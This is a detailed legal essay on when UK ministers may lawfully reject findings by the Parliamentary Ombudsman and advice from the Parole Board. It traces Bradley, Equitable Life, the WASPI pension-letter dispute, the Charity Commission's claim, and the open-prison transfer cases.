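Henry Bradley and three other scheme members then sought judicial review. In their *Claimants’ Statement of Grounds for Judicial Review and Facts Relied On* (2006), they argued that the minister had no cogent or rational reasons for rejecting the first finding. Everyone agreed that he could lawfully refuse a recommendation, but they disagreed about when he could reject a finding. By the time the case reached the Court of Appeal, the judges had three tests to choose from.

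The government proposed the test that was easiest for a minister to satisfy. It argued that he could prefer his own view of the facts if a reasonable minister could hold it, without having to show anything wrong with the Ombudsman's view.

The Ombudsman argued for the strictest rule, that a minister must treat her findings as correct unless a court had quashed them. A department that disagreed would have to take her to court.

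The claimants took a position between the two, and Mr Justice Bean accepted it in the High Court. He held that the Ombudsman's findings of fact bound the minister unless the minister could show objectively that they were flawed, irrational or peripheral, or had genuinely fresh evidence. The judge based this test on two earlier lines of cases.

One case, *Eastleigh* (1988), concerned local government, which has its own ombudsmen under a 1974 Act. A council challenged a local ombudsman's report that had criticised its inspection of a sewer. Lord Donaldson said Parliament had meant councils to accept such reports "loyally", and that a council should not dispute one unless it had first persuaded a court to set it aside. Mr Justice Bean took this to cover only findings, since it would be extraordinary if an ombudsman with no power to give orders could give them "by the back door" through recommendations.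 He saw no reason to treat central government more leniently. Pinsent Masons reports that he thought it absurd that Birmingham City Council should have to accept an ombudsman's findings while the British Potato Council could simply disagree.

In the other cases, one public authority had contradicted what another had decided after a hearing. Lord Neuberger later summarised two of them in the Supreme Court's *Regina (Evans) v Attorney General* (2015). In *Powergen* (1997), a planning inspector held a full inquiry and rejected the argument that the road access to a proposed development would be unsafe. The county council, as the highway authority, then refused to agree to the access works because it still considered them unsafe. The Court of Appeal held that the council could not refuse on that ground. The inspector's conclusion had become "the only properly tenable view on the issue of road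 safety" because of his independence and the way he had reached it.

*Danaei*, also decided in 1997, concerned an Iranian asylum seeker who said he had fled after an adulterous relationship. An immigration adjudicator dismissed his appeal but believed him about the relationship. When the man applied for special permission to stay, the Home Secretary refused, partly because he did not believe the relationship had happened. The Court of Appeal held that the Home Secretary had to accept the adjudicator's finding unless it was demonstrably flawed or new material had come to light.

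The idea is older than either case. In *Coleen Properties* (1971), a London council wanted to clear some decaying houses and buy a sound modern building next to them. By law it could take the extra building only if this was "reasonably necessary" for redeveloping the site. The council called no evidence that it was, and an inspector who visited the site advised leaving the building out. The housing minister overruled him. The Court of Appeal quashed the minister's decision, holding that the question was one of fact and planning judgment rather than policy, and that he had no evidence on which to contradict the inspector. The pensions case was harder because the minister did have arguments for his view.

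### The Court of Appeal's answer

Sir John Chadwick gave the main judgment, and adopted none of the three tests.

Sir John began with the Ombudsman's findings, which nothing in the 1967 Act obliges a department to accept. Parliament created the office to help MPs hold ministers to account, and a minister whom MPs press about refusing compensation will naturally want to explain why he thinks the finding was wrong. Sir John thought a rule preventing this would be "wholly foreign" to the scheme. Oxford University Press' *Chapter 13 notes on key cases* adds that the judges expected a minister to justify refusing a remedy "in the parliamentary arena".

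The High Court's test failed because it focused on the wrong decision. Mr Justice Bean had in effect asked whether the Ombudsman's finding was open to attack. Sir John held that the court had to examine the minister's decision to reject the finding, because that was what the claimants were challenging. Proof that the Ombudsman had been irrational would give the minister a powerful reason to reject the finding, but he could have other reasons.

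That left the government's test, which required only that the minister's own view be rational. Sir John disagreed because Parliament had in 1967 given the job of finding maladministration to an independent investigator with wide powers. A minister who replaces the Ombudsman's conclusion with his own just because he prefers it treats the investigation as if it had never happened. The minister needed a reason for rejecting the finding, and it was not enough "simply to assert that he had a choice". Sir John agreed with the claimants' counsel that the question was whether the rejection rested on cogent reasons.

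| Test | Who supported it | When a minister may reject a finding |
|---|---|---|
| Binding unless quashed | The Ombudsman | Only after a court has set it aside |
| Binding unless flawed | The claimants and the High Court | If he shows that it is flawed, irrational or peripheral, or has fresh evidence |
| Cogent reasons | The Court of Appeal | If he has a reason beyond preferring his own view |
| Any rational view | The government | If a reasonable minister could see the facts differently |

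Suppose a retired clerk complains that an official told her by telephone that her pension was guaranteed, and the official denies it. The Ombudsman interviews both and believes the clerk, but the minister reads the transcripts and believes the official. Under the government's test, he may reject the finding because either account could be true. The Court of Appeal's test does not allow that, because his only reason is that he interprets the same evidence differently, and he did not conduct the interviews.

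Now suppose the minister points out that officials answered such calls from a script that included a warning about winding-up, and that the Ombudsman did not deal with the script in her report. This does not prove her wrong, because the official may have skipped the warning. The minister would probably struggle under the High Court's test, unless the report's omission of the script counted as a flaw, but he would have a fair chance under the Court of Appeal's.

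The ruling left councils and ministers under different rules. Later judges have still treated a local ombudsman's findings as binding on a council that does not challenge them in court. The distinction that Mr Justice Bean thought illogical has therefore survived, but in a milder form, because a body such as the British Potato Council would need a reason to reject the Parliamentary Ombudsman's findings.

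### Which rejections stood

The minister lost on the first finding in both courts. His department had argued that nobody would take a brief, introductory leaflet for a guarantee, and that readers should have looked for details of their own scheme. Sir John held that this did not entitle the minister to reject the finding, even if a rational person could hold that view of readers. Abraham had also criticised the leaflet more pointedly, for giving assurances that the government had never intended to meet. Altmann, who campaigned with the claimants, quotes Sir John's remark that it was "a striking feature" of the case that the minister had still not tried to answer this. A minister's argument may therefore be sensible and still give no reason to reject a finding, if it does not address the criticism on which the finding rests.

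Mr Justice Bean held, however, that rejecting the third finding was lawful. He was not persuaded that the department had weakened the funding minimum in 2002 through maladministration, and he found the Ombudsman's report unclear on the point. His ruling seems to have survived the appeal. Altmann thought a fuller explanation would have won the point. By her account in *Government was defeated in Judicial Review*, the department had looked at how investment markets affected schemes that were still running but had failed to check what would happen to members when one closed. The claimants' lawyers had kept the technical detail short, partly to avoid confusing the judge. Losing the point mattered little, because the Ombudsman had said that her proposals for redress did not rest on the third finding. Neither court seems to have ruled separately on the second finding.

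The two courts disagreed about the finding of injustice. In the High Court, Mr Justice Bean doubted that misleading information had harmed everyone who lost a pension. Some members had never relied on a leaflet, and others could not have protected themselves even if they had known the truth. He told the minister to reconsider the recommendation to restore the pensions, on the basis that maladministration had occurred but its effect in individual cases had not yet been established.

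The claimants cross-appealed and succeeded in part, according to Landmark Chambers' *R (Bradley and others) v Secretary of State for Work & Pensions*. According to Altmann, the Court of Appeal held that the minister had to accept that his department had caused injustice beyond financial loss, including distress, uncertainty and the lost chance to make an informed choice. For example, a 50-year-old whose scheme failed in 2002 might be unable to prove that a clearer leaflet would have led her to save elsewhere, but she could still say that the government had deprived her of the chance to decide.

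None of this entitled the claimants to the money, since the minister could lawfully have refused the recommendation again after reconsidering it.

### Whether the test asks for more than rationality

On one reading, *Bradley* added nothing to the ordinary law. Sir John used the word "irrational" throughout, and in effect treated the Ombudsman's role as a consideration that the 1967 Act implicitly requires ministers to take into account.

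But the result can differ from that of the ordinary test. After *Bradley*, a minister may hold a reasonable view of a leaflet and still act unlawfully by rejecting the Ombudsman's view of it. It seems best to regard this as a rationality test that is stricter because Parliament has already asked the Ombudsman to answer the question. That would also explain why the minister's "cogent" reasons need not convince the judge that he is right and the Ombudsman wrong.

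In *Evans*, Lord Neuberger compared the *Bradley* test with stricter ones. The case was about letters that Prince Charles had written to ministers. A tribunal with the status of the High Court had ordered the government to release some of them, and the Attorney General used a statutory power to override the order. The Supreme Court held by five to two that he had acted unlawfully. Lord Neuberger, with whom two other judges agreed, said that *Bradley* had set a "somewhat lower threshold" than *Powergen* or *Danaei*. In his view, a minister could not override a court merely because he disagreed with it on the same material, however good his arguments. Lord Neuberger was inclined to think that something like the *Bradley* test would be enough for overriding the Information Commissioner, an expert regulator who does not hold public hearings.

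He said that how far an earlier conclusion binds a later decision-maker depends on the nature of the conclusion, the status of each body, the part each plays in the statutory scheme, and the procedure each followed. A conclusion reached after a public hearing with cross-examination carries much more weight than one based on a private study of documents. Most scientific committees would rank below the Ombudsman on these factors, since they can seldom compel evidence and rarely settle a dispute between two parties.

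Sir John had framed his principles around findings of fact, but Lord Neuberger thought they must apply equally to opinions and assessments. The view taken of a road junction's safety in *Powergen* was an assessment, and so was much of what the Ombudsman had decided about the leaflets. A minister therefore cannot avoid the test simply by calling an adviser's conclusion a matter of judgment.

The legal scholar Jason Varuhas sharply criticised *Bradley* in writing for the Judicial Power Project, a programme at the think tank Policy Exchange that argues against judicial overreach. He called the courts' review of ministers' decisions to reject the Ombudsman's findings "exceptionally intrusive". He argued that the judges had judged the merits, by comparing the minister's reasons with the Ombudsman's and finding hers more convincing, without showing that his were absurd. He also argued that they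 had taken over Parliament's job, since MPs created the Ombudsman to help them question ministers and could decide for themselves whether a minister's answer was good enough.

Varuhas's objection is not quite fair to the leaflet ruling. Mr Justice Bean had held that no reasonable minister could deny that the leaflet, PEC 3, was incomplete and potentially misleading, and Sir John agreed, so the government would have lost on that point even under its own test. The objection has more force against the court's test, because a judge who must decide whether a reason is "cogent" will find it hard not to ask whether it persuades her. Later courts have had to deal with that problem over the insurer Equitable Life, and in 2024 the Court of Appeal read *Bradley* more narrowly in the Parole Board cases.

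One reply published by the Judicial Power Project pointed out that the High Court had rejected a similar argument years before, when a complainant challenged the Ombudsman's handling of her case. The court observed that many people in government answer to both Parliament and the courts. The history of the pensions report partly supports this reply. The Commons committee that oversees the Ombudsman's work examined the affair and sided with her, but the government still did not accept the first finding. Although MPs can embarrass a minister who has a majority, they can't easily make him give a reason for his decision.

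Although the judgment gave Abraham, the Parliamentary Ombudsman, less than she had asked for, she welcomed it in her annual report for 2007–08 as reinforcing her constitutional position. She also accepted that her findings did not bind the government. Yeom (2019) found in *The Legality of Walking Away from Public Service Ombudsman Reports* that later British decisions had largely followed *Bradley*.

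### What the pensioners received

Most of the money resulted from political decisions, and the government had promised it before the Court of Appeal ruled. Ministers had set up a Financial Assistance Scheme in 2004, at first only for people close to retirement, and widened it in stages under pressure from campaigners, MPs and the courts. In January 2007 the European Court of Justice held that British law gave too little protection to the pensions of workers whose employers became insolvent. The High Court's ruling in *Bradley* followed a month later. In December 2007 the work and pensions secretary, Peter Hain, announced that the scheme would pay every victim at about the level of the Pension Protection Fund, which covers pension schemes that failed more recently. For most people that meant roughly 90 per cent of the pension they had built up, subject to a cap.

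His successor, James Purnell, still wanted to appeal to the House of Lords against the requirement of cogent reasons, but the Lords never heard the case. On the day of the Court of Appeal's judgment, Altmann complained that the new money was not yet reaching people. She also objected that the government classed it as "assistance" rather than "compensation", and that nobody had apologised.

The payments were also worth less over time than the pensions they replaced. The scheme gave no inflation increases on pension earned before April 1997, and many older members had earned most of their pension before then. In the November 2025 Budget, the government promised to start these increases in January 2027 for people whose original schemes had provided them.

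## Equitable Life and women's state pensions

Claimants have since relied on the requirement of cogent reasons in two larger disputes. Savers with the insurer Equitable Life partly won their case against the Treasury in 2009. Women born in the 1950s, who say the government told them too late that their state pension age was rising, made ministers withdraw one refusal of compensation and are now challenging a second. In both disputes ministers rejected some of the Ombudsman's findings and refused to pay what the Ombudsman proposed. Courts judge the rejection of findings by a different standard from the refusal to pay.

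### Ten findings about an insurer

Equitable Life, Britain's oldest mutual life insurer, had sold pensions with guarantees that became expensive to honour. In July 2000 the House of Lords ruled that the way the insurer set some customers' bonuses broke its contracts. Equitable closed its main fund to new business that December, then cut the value of existing policies. Out-Law News' *Government was wrong to reject Equitable Life findings, says Ombudsman* put the number of people affected at over a million and their losses at more than £4 billion.

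Ann Abraham, who had also investigated the lost company pensions, spent four years examining how the authorities had supervised Equitable. In her July 2008 report, she made ten findings of maladministration and concluded that six of the failures had caused injustice. Several findings concerned the Government Actuary's Department, which checked insurers' financial returns. Its actuaries had not asked whether Equitable could afford its bonuses, or whether it could justify the interest rate it used in valuing its business. Abraham thought this had made the returns unreliable. She recommended an apology, and a compensation scheme for people who had lost more than they would have with a comparable company.

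In January 2009 the Treasury accepted five findings in full and four in part, and rejected one. It accepted that injustice had resulted in only four instances. It apologised for the failures it accepted but refused the compensation scheme, arguing that Equitable bore much of the blame, that the cost would fall on the public, and that governments do not generally compensate people for poor regulation. Instead, it offered discretionary payments to those who had suffered "disproportionate impact". It appointed Sir John Chadwick, who had given the main judgment in *Bradley* and had since left the bench, to advise on these payments. Under his instructions, he had to disregard any finding that the government had not accepted, so each rejection reduced the losses he could count.

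Abraham replied in *Injustice unremedied* (2009) that the Treasury had not dealt with the grounds for her findings. She also objected that officials had raised the argument about regulators with her only after seeing her provisional findings, although they had discussed remedies with her office for years. She added that Parliament had given these regulators no immunity at the time.

### Findings and recommendations in court

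A policyholders' group sought judicial review. In *Equitable Members Action Group v Her Majesty's Treasury* (2009), Lord Justice Carnwath and Mr Justice Gross held that the cogent reasons test applied only when a minister rejected the Ombudsman's findings, whether of maladministration or of injustice. A minister who refuses to follow a recommendation need only satisfy the ordinary test of rationality. The judges added that a court would be cautious about intervening over a compensation scheme, because the decision involves allocating public money.

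The distinction makes sense given what the Ombudsman investigates. After investigating for four years, Abraham knew more than ministers about what the actuaries had failed to ask. But she had not studied how else the government might spend several billion pounds, and she acknowledged in her report that this was a question for Parliament and the government.

The judges declined to define "cogent" further, but they said what would count for and against a minister. Abraham's findings were hard to reject because her investigation was complex, she had taken advice from actuaries and other experts, and the public bodies had had ample opportunity to challenge her before she reported. Rejection would be easier to justify if the minister could show that she had made a mistake of fact or law, or if the government had done work that she had not. Commissioning a new study will therefore usually help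 a minister who dislikes a finding more than writing a new argument.

In rejecting Abraham's findings on the returns from the 1990s, the Treasury had concentrated on whether Equitable complied with the rules. But Abraham had criticised the government for not asking questions that the returns raised, and a return can raise questions even if it complies with the rules. The court held that the Treasury's reasons for rejecting those findings were not cogent. The work and pensions secretary had made much the same mistake over the leaflet in *Bradley*.

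The policyholders lost on other points. They argued that the Financial Services Authority, by then the regulator, should have published its internal doubts about Equitable's solvency in October 2001. According to Out-Law News' *Equitable Life policyholders claim court victory*, the court saw obvious dangers in a regulator airing such doubts before it knew enough to tell whether they were well founded. The challenge to the discretionary payments also failed, because they could not show that the government's plan was irrational.

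In HM Treasury's *The Prudential Regulation of the Equitable Life Assurance Society* (November 2009), the government conceded that the failure to ask questions about bonuses and interest rates in the returns for 1990 to 1996 had caused injustice. It also conceded that the actuaries had caused injustice by ignoring signs that the credit rating agency Standard & Poor's was misreading Equitable's financial strength. The government now accepted seven findings in full and two in part, and still rejected one. The number of instances of injustice it accepted rose from four to nine, more than Abraham's six because the Treasury counted separate failings within a single finding.

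The Treasury then rewrote Sir John's instructions to cover the new concessions. Paul Braithwaite, general secretary of the policyholders' group, said the original plan would have limited payments to losses after 1999, and that the ruling moved the starting date back to July 1991. The claimants won no right to payment, but their case widened the payments because the government had chosen to tie them to the findings it accepted. If the government had refused to pay anybody, the same ruling might have led only to a broader apology.

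### The late letters

The Pensions Act 1995 raised women's state pension age from 60 to 65 in stages, starting in 2010. A 2011 Act sped up the change and brought forward a rise to 66. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) advertised the first change and printed leaflets about it, but did not start writing to the women individually until April 2009. Many said they had learned of it too late to plan. The campaign Women Against State Pension Inequality (WASPI) took up their case. It objects to how the government told women about the higher pension age, not to the higher age itself.

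The Ombudsman's office began investigating in 2018 and published its final report in March 2024. It found no fault with the department's publicity up to 2004. But in August 2005 officials failed to act on research showing that women needed information tailored to them, and then let a November 2006 proposal to write to the women wait for more than a year. These failures delayed the letters by 28 months, which the Ombudsman classed as maladministration.

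The Ombudsman examined six sample complaints. The six women had lost opportunities to make informed decisions and had lost some of their sense of personal autonomy and financial control, but they had suffered no direct financial loss. The Ombudsman would have recommended between £1,000 and £2,950 for each of them, and a remedy for other women who had suffered in the same way. Paying all women born in the 1950s at that level would have cost between £3.5 billion and £10.5 billion. The Ombudsman asked Parliament to find a way to provide a remedy.

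On 17 December 2024 Liz Kendall, then work and pensions secretary, accepted the finding of maladministration and apologised for the delay. But she rejected the Ombudsman's approach to injustice and refused compensation. A former Treasury lawyer, writing in Prospect's *What the Waspi legal claim tells us about UK law and policy* (2025), found this a strange ground for refusal. In his view the real reason was that payment would be "too expensive and too much bother", and the High Court might well have deferred to ministers on that. By disputing the injustice instead, he argued, Kendall had made her decision subject to the stricter test.

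WASPI sought judicial review in March 2025. A claimant first needs a judge's permission, which filters out cases with no realistic prospect of success. Mr Justice Swift granted permission on every ground. The Ombudsman made submissions supporting WASPI.

### Research the minister had not seen

During the case, WASPI learned of a report that officials had not shown to Kendall. Between December 2004 and December 2006 the department had sent 16 million people an unsolicited forecast of their state pension. It commissioned a study of the results and published it in 2007. DWP's *Government’s new decision* (2026) explains that officials left the study out of their advice because they understood it to be about whether forecasts improved people's knowledge of pensions. But the researchers had also asked who read the forecasts, and found that 59 per cent of women in their fifties and 30 per cent of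 people in their forties had read at least some of the mailing.

These figures mattered because the department had been arguing that few women would have read an earlier letter. During the Ombudsman's investigation it had relied on a study of letters sent in 2014, which only about 26 per cent of people aged 50 to 63 had read and remembered. The study Kendall did not see covered letters sent almost exactly when the Ombudsman thought the department should have started writing, and it found that a much higher share of women in their fifties had read them.

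A minister may rely on her officials' summary, as the court accepted in the herbal substance case, but she cannot weigh evidence that the summary leaves out. If that evidence is so obviously material that no reasonable minister would have ignored it, her decision is unlawful even if the officials made an honest mistake. The officials' explanation here may well be true, but it would not have helped much in court, because Kendall's decision depended heavily on how many women would have read a letter.

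On 11 November 2025 Kendall's successor, Pat McFadden, told Parliament that he would make a new decision. The parties settled on 2 December, a week before the trial, so no judge had to decide the point. The government promised to consider all the evidence afresh and finish within 12 weeks, and it paid £180,000 of WASPI's legal costs, about half the total.

The episode also shows how hard it is for outsiders to discover this kind of error. A refusal letter lists what the minister considered, but a reader cannot tell what was missing from her papers. WASPI's *The DWP is still defying the Ombudsman* (2026) reports that the campaign received the internal records only after the judge had given permission, and some of them only after WASPI's lawyers had objected to the government withholding them.

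### The second refusal

McFadden refused compensation again on 29 January 2026. His department gave four main reasons, and a court would not judge them all the same way.

| Reason | What it concerns | Test it would probably face |
|---|---|---|
| Most women would not have read an earlier letter | The finding of injustice | Cogent reasons |
| Most women knew the pension age was rising | Mainly remedy, but partly who suffered injustice | Rationality, or cogent reasons where it contradicts a finding |
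| No workable scheme could pay the right women | Remedy | Rationality |
| Compensation would cost too much | Remedy | Rationality, applied cautiously |

The department now cited the 2007 study in its own support. Women born in the 1950s had been in their mid-forties to mid-fifties then, so it took a rough midpoint between the figures for the two age groups and estimated that about 45 per cent had read the forecast. It also cited other surveys in which a minority remembered similar mailings, and noted that people who knew little about pensions were the least likely to read them. Three of the six sample complainants, it added, could not remember receiving any letter, although it had sent letters to all six. The Ombudsman had nevertheless assumed that all six would have read an earlier letter, which the department called a "logical flaw".

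WASPI answers that the Ombudsman never assumed every woman would read a letter and act on it. It also says the government has ignored half of the injustice. The Ombudsman thought that one of the sample complainants, Ms W, could not realistically have made different financial choices with more notice, but that she had still suffered from not knowing. WASPI adds that officials themselves thought in 2006 and 2007 that personal letters were necessary and likely to work. In February 2026 Paula Sussex, the current Ombudsman, complained to a Commons committee that the government had mischaracterised her office's findings on the effect of the delay, according to the summary in Beyond the Vote's *Letter from Paula Sussex, Ombudsman and Chair, Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman* (2026).

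This is the government's best chance of showing a cogent reason, because it has gathered evidence and identified a particular step in the Ombudsman's reasoning. WASPI's point about autonomy is a good answer to the claim that many women would have done nothing differently, but a weaker answer to the claim that they would not have read the letter, because an unread letter would not have given them more control over their lives. The government can also admit that the delay was maladministration and deny that it did much harm without contradicting itself.

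The readership figures do not rule out injustice, however. If 45 per cent of about 3.5 million women had read an earlier letter, more than 1.5 million would have read it, although many of them already knew their pension age. The department accepts that it could treat every woman as having lost a chance of reading a letter and reduce her payment accordingly, but it rejects this as a "blunt instrument", which is an objection to a method of payment. The surveys are better evidence of how many women suffered injustice, and how much, than of whether the Ombudsman was right to find any.

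The department's second reason was that most women already knew about the change. In 2006, 90 per cent of people aged 45 to 54 said they knew that women's pension age was rising, and in a separate academic study, 85 per cent of women aged 48 to 59 were aware of it. The department admitted that it did not know what those women believed about their own pension age, but thought it reasonable to expect them to check.

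In its *Briefing for MPs* (2026), WASPI replies that only about 200 of the 1,950 people in the 90 per cent survey were women born in the 1950s, and that knowing about a general change is different from knowing that it applies to you. In a 2004 survey, only 43 per cent of all the women affected, including much younger ones, knew that their own pension age was no longer 60. The Deputy Ombudsman told MPs that the government had picked out parts of some surveys and left out others. He added that the department knew at the time that the women it wanted to inform were unaware.

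The government and the Ombudsman agree that a woman who already knew her own pension age suffered no injustice. The government can also rationally decide not to compensate women who could have looked up their pension age. Its position is weaker if it means that a woman who had heard about the change, but did not know it affected her, lost nothing when her letter came late. The Ombudsman found otherwise, so the government would need a cogent reason to disagree. The department also accepts that 10 to 15 per cent of the women, or roughly 350,000 to 525,000, did not know about the change at all in 2006.

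The third reason was practical. The department estimated that if half the women applied, assessing each claim would take about 1,850 staff two to three years and cost £275 million. Letting women certify their own claims would cost about £90 million, but officials could not check what anyone had known twenty years earlier. A flat payment would go to many women who had lost nothing. The Ombudsman had anticipated this problem and suggested that a standard payment might be acceptable, even though it would overpay some women and underpay others. The Commons Work and Pensions Committee proposed fixed rules based on how far a woman's pension age had moved and how much notice she had received. A minister can rationally reject a faster but less precise scheme, even if nobody is paid as a result.

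The last reason was cost. The department estimated that paying everyone would cost between £3.5 billion and £10.3 billion, compared with its own annual running costs of about £11 billion. The Ombudsman had written that limited resources were no excuse for denying people a fair remedy. WASPI argues that the government has overstated the cost and could spread payments over several years. These are arguments about priorities, and after *Equitable Members Action Group* a judge is unlikely to accept them as grounds for quashing the refusal.

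The government refused to pay the six sample complainants because the department thought it would be unfair to pay them and not others in the same position. Cost does not explain the refusal, since the six would have received at most £17,700 between them. Officials would not have had to guess what each woman knew and when, because the Ombudsman had investigated this. The department's reason is probably rational, but it means that the women with the best evidence receive nothing because other people's evidence is poor.

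### Where the new claim stands

WASPI filed a new claim within three months of the second refusal, with 5,180 pages of evidence. The government opposed permission for the case to proceed, and on 17 August 2026 WASPI was still waiting for a judge to decide. On 20 October the pensions minister, Torsten Bell, estimated in a parliamentary answer that the litigation would cost the government about £120,000 plus VAT (Duncan-Jordan and Bell, 2026, *Women against State Pension Inequality*). No decision on permission appears to have been reported since.

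If the case is heard, the outcome may depend largely on whether the government's reasons for refusing a remedy can stand without its reasons for rejecting the finding of injustice. WASPI says that if the government rejected that finding unlawfully, its refusal to pay is invalid too. The department seems to have prepared for this argument, since it wrote that it had not refused compensation "solely" because most women would not have read a letter. The government could argue that it would very probably have refused anyway. In *Bradley*, though, the High Court made the minister reconsider the recommendation once he had to accept that there had been maladministration. A minister who accepts that many people suffered may weigh the cost of compensation differently from one who thinks that few did.

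WASPI acknowledges that the court cannot order compensation, and that the present government is very unlikely to pay it even if it loses.

### A criticised body sues the Ombudsman

The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, itself went to court to try to overturn the Ombudsman's conclusions. Lara Hall had told the Commission that a charity's chair had sexually exploited her, and Damian Murray had told it that another charity had concealed a priest's abuse of school pupils. In 2024 the Ombudsman found that the Commission could not show that it had used the relevant facts to assess the risks in either case.

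The Commission threatened to challenge the report on Murray's complaint but then decided not to. It recorded that it did not accept the criticisms of its decisions, but it agreed to review both cases. In March 2025 the Ombudsman decided that the reviews had not put right the injustice and that she would lay special reports before Parliament. The Commission sought judicial review of that decision. It argued, among other things, that the Ombudsman had judged the merits of its regulatory decisions, which the 1967 Act does not authorise her to do where there is no maladministration.

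Fordham (2026), in *Charity Commission v Ombudsman (Hall and Murray)*, refused permission for the Commission's claim. The claim no longer had any practical effect, because the Commons had ordered the Ombudsman to hand over the reports. The judge also thought it unarguable. The Commission had failed to contest the findings when it could in 2024, and it could not attack them indirectly a year later. It also could not insist that the Ombudsman consider only whether the reviews had taken place, since a poor review would leave Hall and Murray no better informed.

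Courts have accepted since *Dyer* (1994) that they can review the Ombudsman's reports, but a body that wants one quashed must act promptly. A minister can reject a finding without asking a court to quash the report. The DWP says the 2024 pensions report contains a logical flaw, but it never went to court to have the report quashed. The rule the Ombudsman proposed in *Bradley* would therefore have required the DWP to accept the finding of injustice, but the rule the Court of Appeal adopted still lets it give the flaw as its reason for disagreeing. The judge will decide whether that reason is cogent.

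Complainants can challenge the Ombudsman too. WASPI brought an earlier claim over a draft of the pensions report, arguing that it defined the women's injustice too narrowly. Bindmans' *WASPI settlement papers* (2023) show that the dispute was settled without a trial. WASPI says the next draft was somewhat better.

The Charity Commission's claim also led the Commons to refer the Commission's actions to the Committee of Privileges, on the same day it ordered the reports. The committee's *Oral evidence* (2025) includes the questioning of the Commission's interim chair and chief executive that November.

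## The Parole Board's risk assessments

The Parole Board advises the justice secretary on whether prisoners can safely move to open prisons. This requires it to predict what prisoners will do, whereas the Parliamentary Ombudsman investigates what a department has already done. Officials often disagree with the Board's predictions, and the prisoners often sue. In *Carrigan, R (on the application of) v Secretary of State for Justice*, decided in July 2024, Mr Justice Fordham listed 21 judgments on when a minister may reject the Board's advice, twelve of them from the previous eighteen months. These judgments contain much of what English judges have said about ministers who disagree with experts about risk.

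### Moving to an open prison

The prison service sorts adult male prisoners into categories A to D, and only those in category D can live in an open prison. Open prisons have few staff and little physical security. Prisoners there may leave on temporary licence to work or see their families, sometimes unsupervised. For someone serving a life sentence, a period in an open prison is often the last test before release.

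A Parole Board panel reads a dossier on the prisoner, then usually questions him and the psychologists and probation officers who know him. It first considers whether to direct his release, which would bind the minister. If it does not direct release, it may recommend a move to an open prison, which the minister can refuse. Officials often make this decision for the minister. In Woody Carrigan's case, a head of casework wrote a two-page recommendation to reject the Board's advice, and the head of the prison service's Public Protection Group approved it three days later.

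The justice secretary also writes the criteria, so a prisoner who challenges a refusal as irrational has to argue the case under a standard that the minister set. Under the policy that applied to Sneddon and Oakley, he could reject a recommendation if there was not a "wholly persuasive case" for the move. In 2022 ministers replaced this with a test that included whether the move would undermine public confidence in criminal justice. A year later they dropped that test and brought back the wholly persuasive case, this time as a condition of every transfer. Since August 2023 the Board has advised on whether the prisoner has reduced his risk enough and is unlikely to abscond, and the minister alone has judged whether the case is wholly persuasive.

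### Fact, risk and advantage

In 1986 Nezar Hindawi tried to blow up an Israeli airliner with a bomb hidden in the bag of his pregnant fiancée, who knew nothing about it. A court sentenced him to 45 years. By 2009 he was one of a handful of prisoners whose release on parole still needed the minister's agreement. The Independent reported that the justice secretary, Jack Straw, rejected the Board's recommendation to release him for deportation to Jordan. The panel that heard Hindawi give evidence believed his claim that he had given up violence in the early 1990s, but Straw did not believe it.

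Lord Justice Thomas (2011), in *Hindawi, R (on the application of) v Secretary of State for Justice*, distinguished findings of fact from assessments of risk. A minister who had not seen the witnesses needed a "very good reason" to reject the panel's findings of fact, much as an appeal court rarely overturns a trial judge's opinion of a witness. The minister could form his own view of the risk if he gave appropriate respect to the Board's view, because people who assess risk can reasonably differ.

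Straw was badly placed to decide whether Hindawi was lying. He had no transcript of the hearing, because his ministry had refused to pay half the cost of one. The official who had unsuccessfully argued against release before the Board drafted most of the case for rejecting its advice, and Straw's papers contained no arguments for accepting it. The court quashed his refusal.

Fact and risk were hard to separate in Karl Oakley's case. Oakley had killed his former partner, Taylor Burrows, in 2009, and doctors later diagnosed him with autism. In 2021 a panel that included two psychiatrists read a 669-page dossier and questioned six witnesses. His probation officer in the community thought he needed more help with controlling his emotions before he left a closed prison, but she could not tell the panel who would provide it. The panel concluded that there was no further work for him to do in closed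 conditions. That conclusion was partly a finding of fact about which courses prisons run and partly a judgment about what Oakley needed.

In *Oakley, R (on the application of) v Secretary of State for Justice* (2022), Mr Justice Chamberlain asked whether the Board had a particular advantage over the minister on the point in dispute. He thought it unhelpful to classify the point as a question of fact or an assessment of risk. A panel can gain an advantage by seeing a witness give evidence, or when its own experts and both sides' lawyers question the psychiatrists, for example on whether a personality disorder or a mental illness explains a man's behaviour. The minister needed a very good reason to disagree on such points. The minister had more freedom over the final decision, which weighs the prisoner's interests against the public's, because he answers to Parliament for it.

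Officials refused the move about five weeks after the panel recommended it. The first caseworker to review the case favoured the move, but within a week more senior officials decided against it. Their letter mostly summarised the panel's report. They added that he should finish the work on his emotions before moving, but did not explain why they doubted the panel's conclusion that closed prisons offered no such work. Chamberlain quashed the refusal because the officials' reasons were inadequate.

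Judge Keyser, who heard Oakley's challenge to a second refusal in 2024, agreed with most of this but doubted that a panel always has an advantage when experts disagree. He thought that someone watching two psychiatrists argue may be swayed by their manner, and that a reader of the transcript may judge the argument just as well.

Other judges demanded more of the minister. In May 2023 Mrs Justice Steyn quashed a refusal partly because the minister had given no good reason for it, according to No5 Chambers' *Transfers to open prison* (2023). That December, in Robert Sneddon's case, Mr Justice Fordham set out a general rule. The minister needed a very good reason to reject the Board's view on matters where it had a significant advantage, among which the judge included expert predictions of risk. On other matters the minister still needed a good reason, such as a flaw in the panel's assessment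 or new information.

### The Court of Appeal starts again

In October 2024 Lady Carr declined to choose between these versions and went back to the legislation. Under the Prison Act 1952, only the justice secretary decides on transfers, and if he consults the Board he can tell it what to take into account. She concluded that nobody should presume the Board is right. The minister may reject a reasonable recommendation without finding fault in it, provided his own view is reasonable too.

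She also thought Fordham's rule would leave the minister very little to decide. It required a very good reason for disagreeing about a witness's credibility, any fact that emerged from evidence at a hearing, or an expert evaluation of risk, and a parole panel considers almost nothing else. Judges would also have had to separate good reasons from very good ones, and to quash a refusal if the reason for it was only good.

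Lady Carr found support in *Gilbert*, a 2015 Court of Appeal decision that she thought later judges had neglected. The High Court's earlier judgment in *Gilbert, R (On the Application Of) v Secretary Of State For Justice* records that the prisoner had failed to return to prison in June 2013. A policy introduced in May 2014 then made him ineligible for an open prison unless there were exceptional circumstances. He argued that the minister should ask the Board for its general view in such cases and normally follow it. Lord Justice Sales rejected this argument, holding that the minister could set his own policy and could refuse a recommendation as long as he acted rationally.

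Sales had also written that the minister could refuse if there was "sufficient good reason", and the prisoners in 2024 relied on those words. Lady Carr took them to mean only that a rational minister will give the Board's views due weight. Both readings are possible, but hers fits better with the rest of what Sales wrote.

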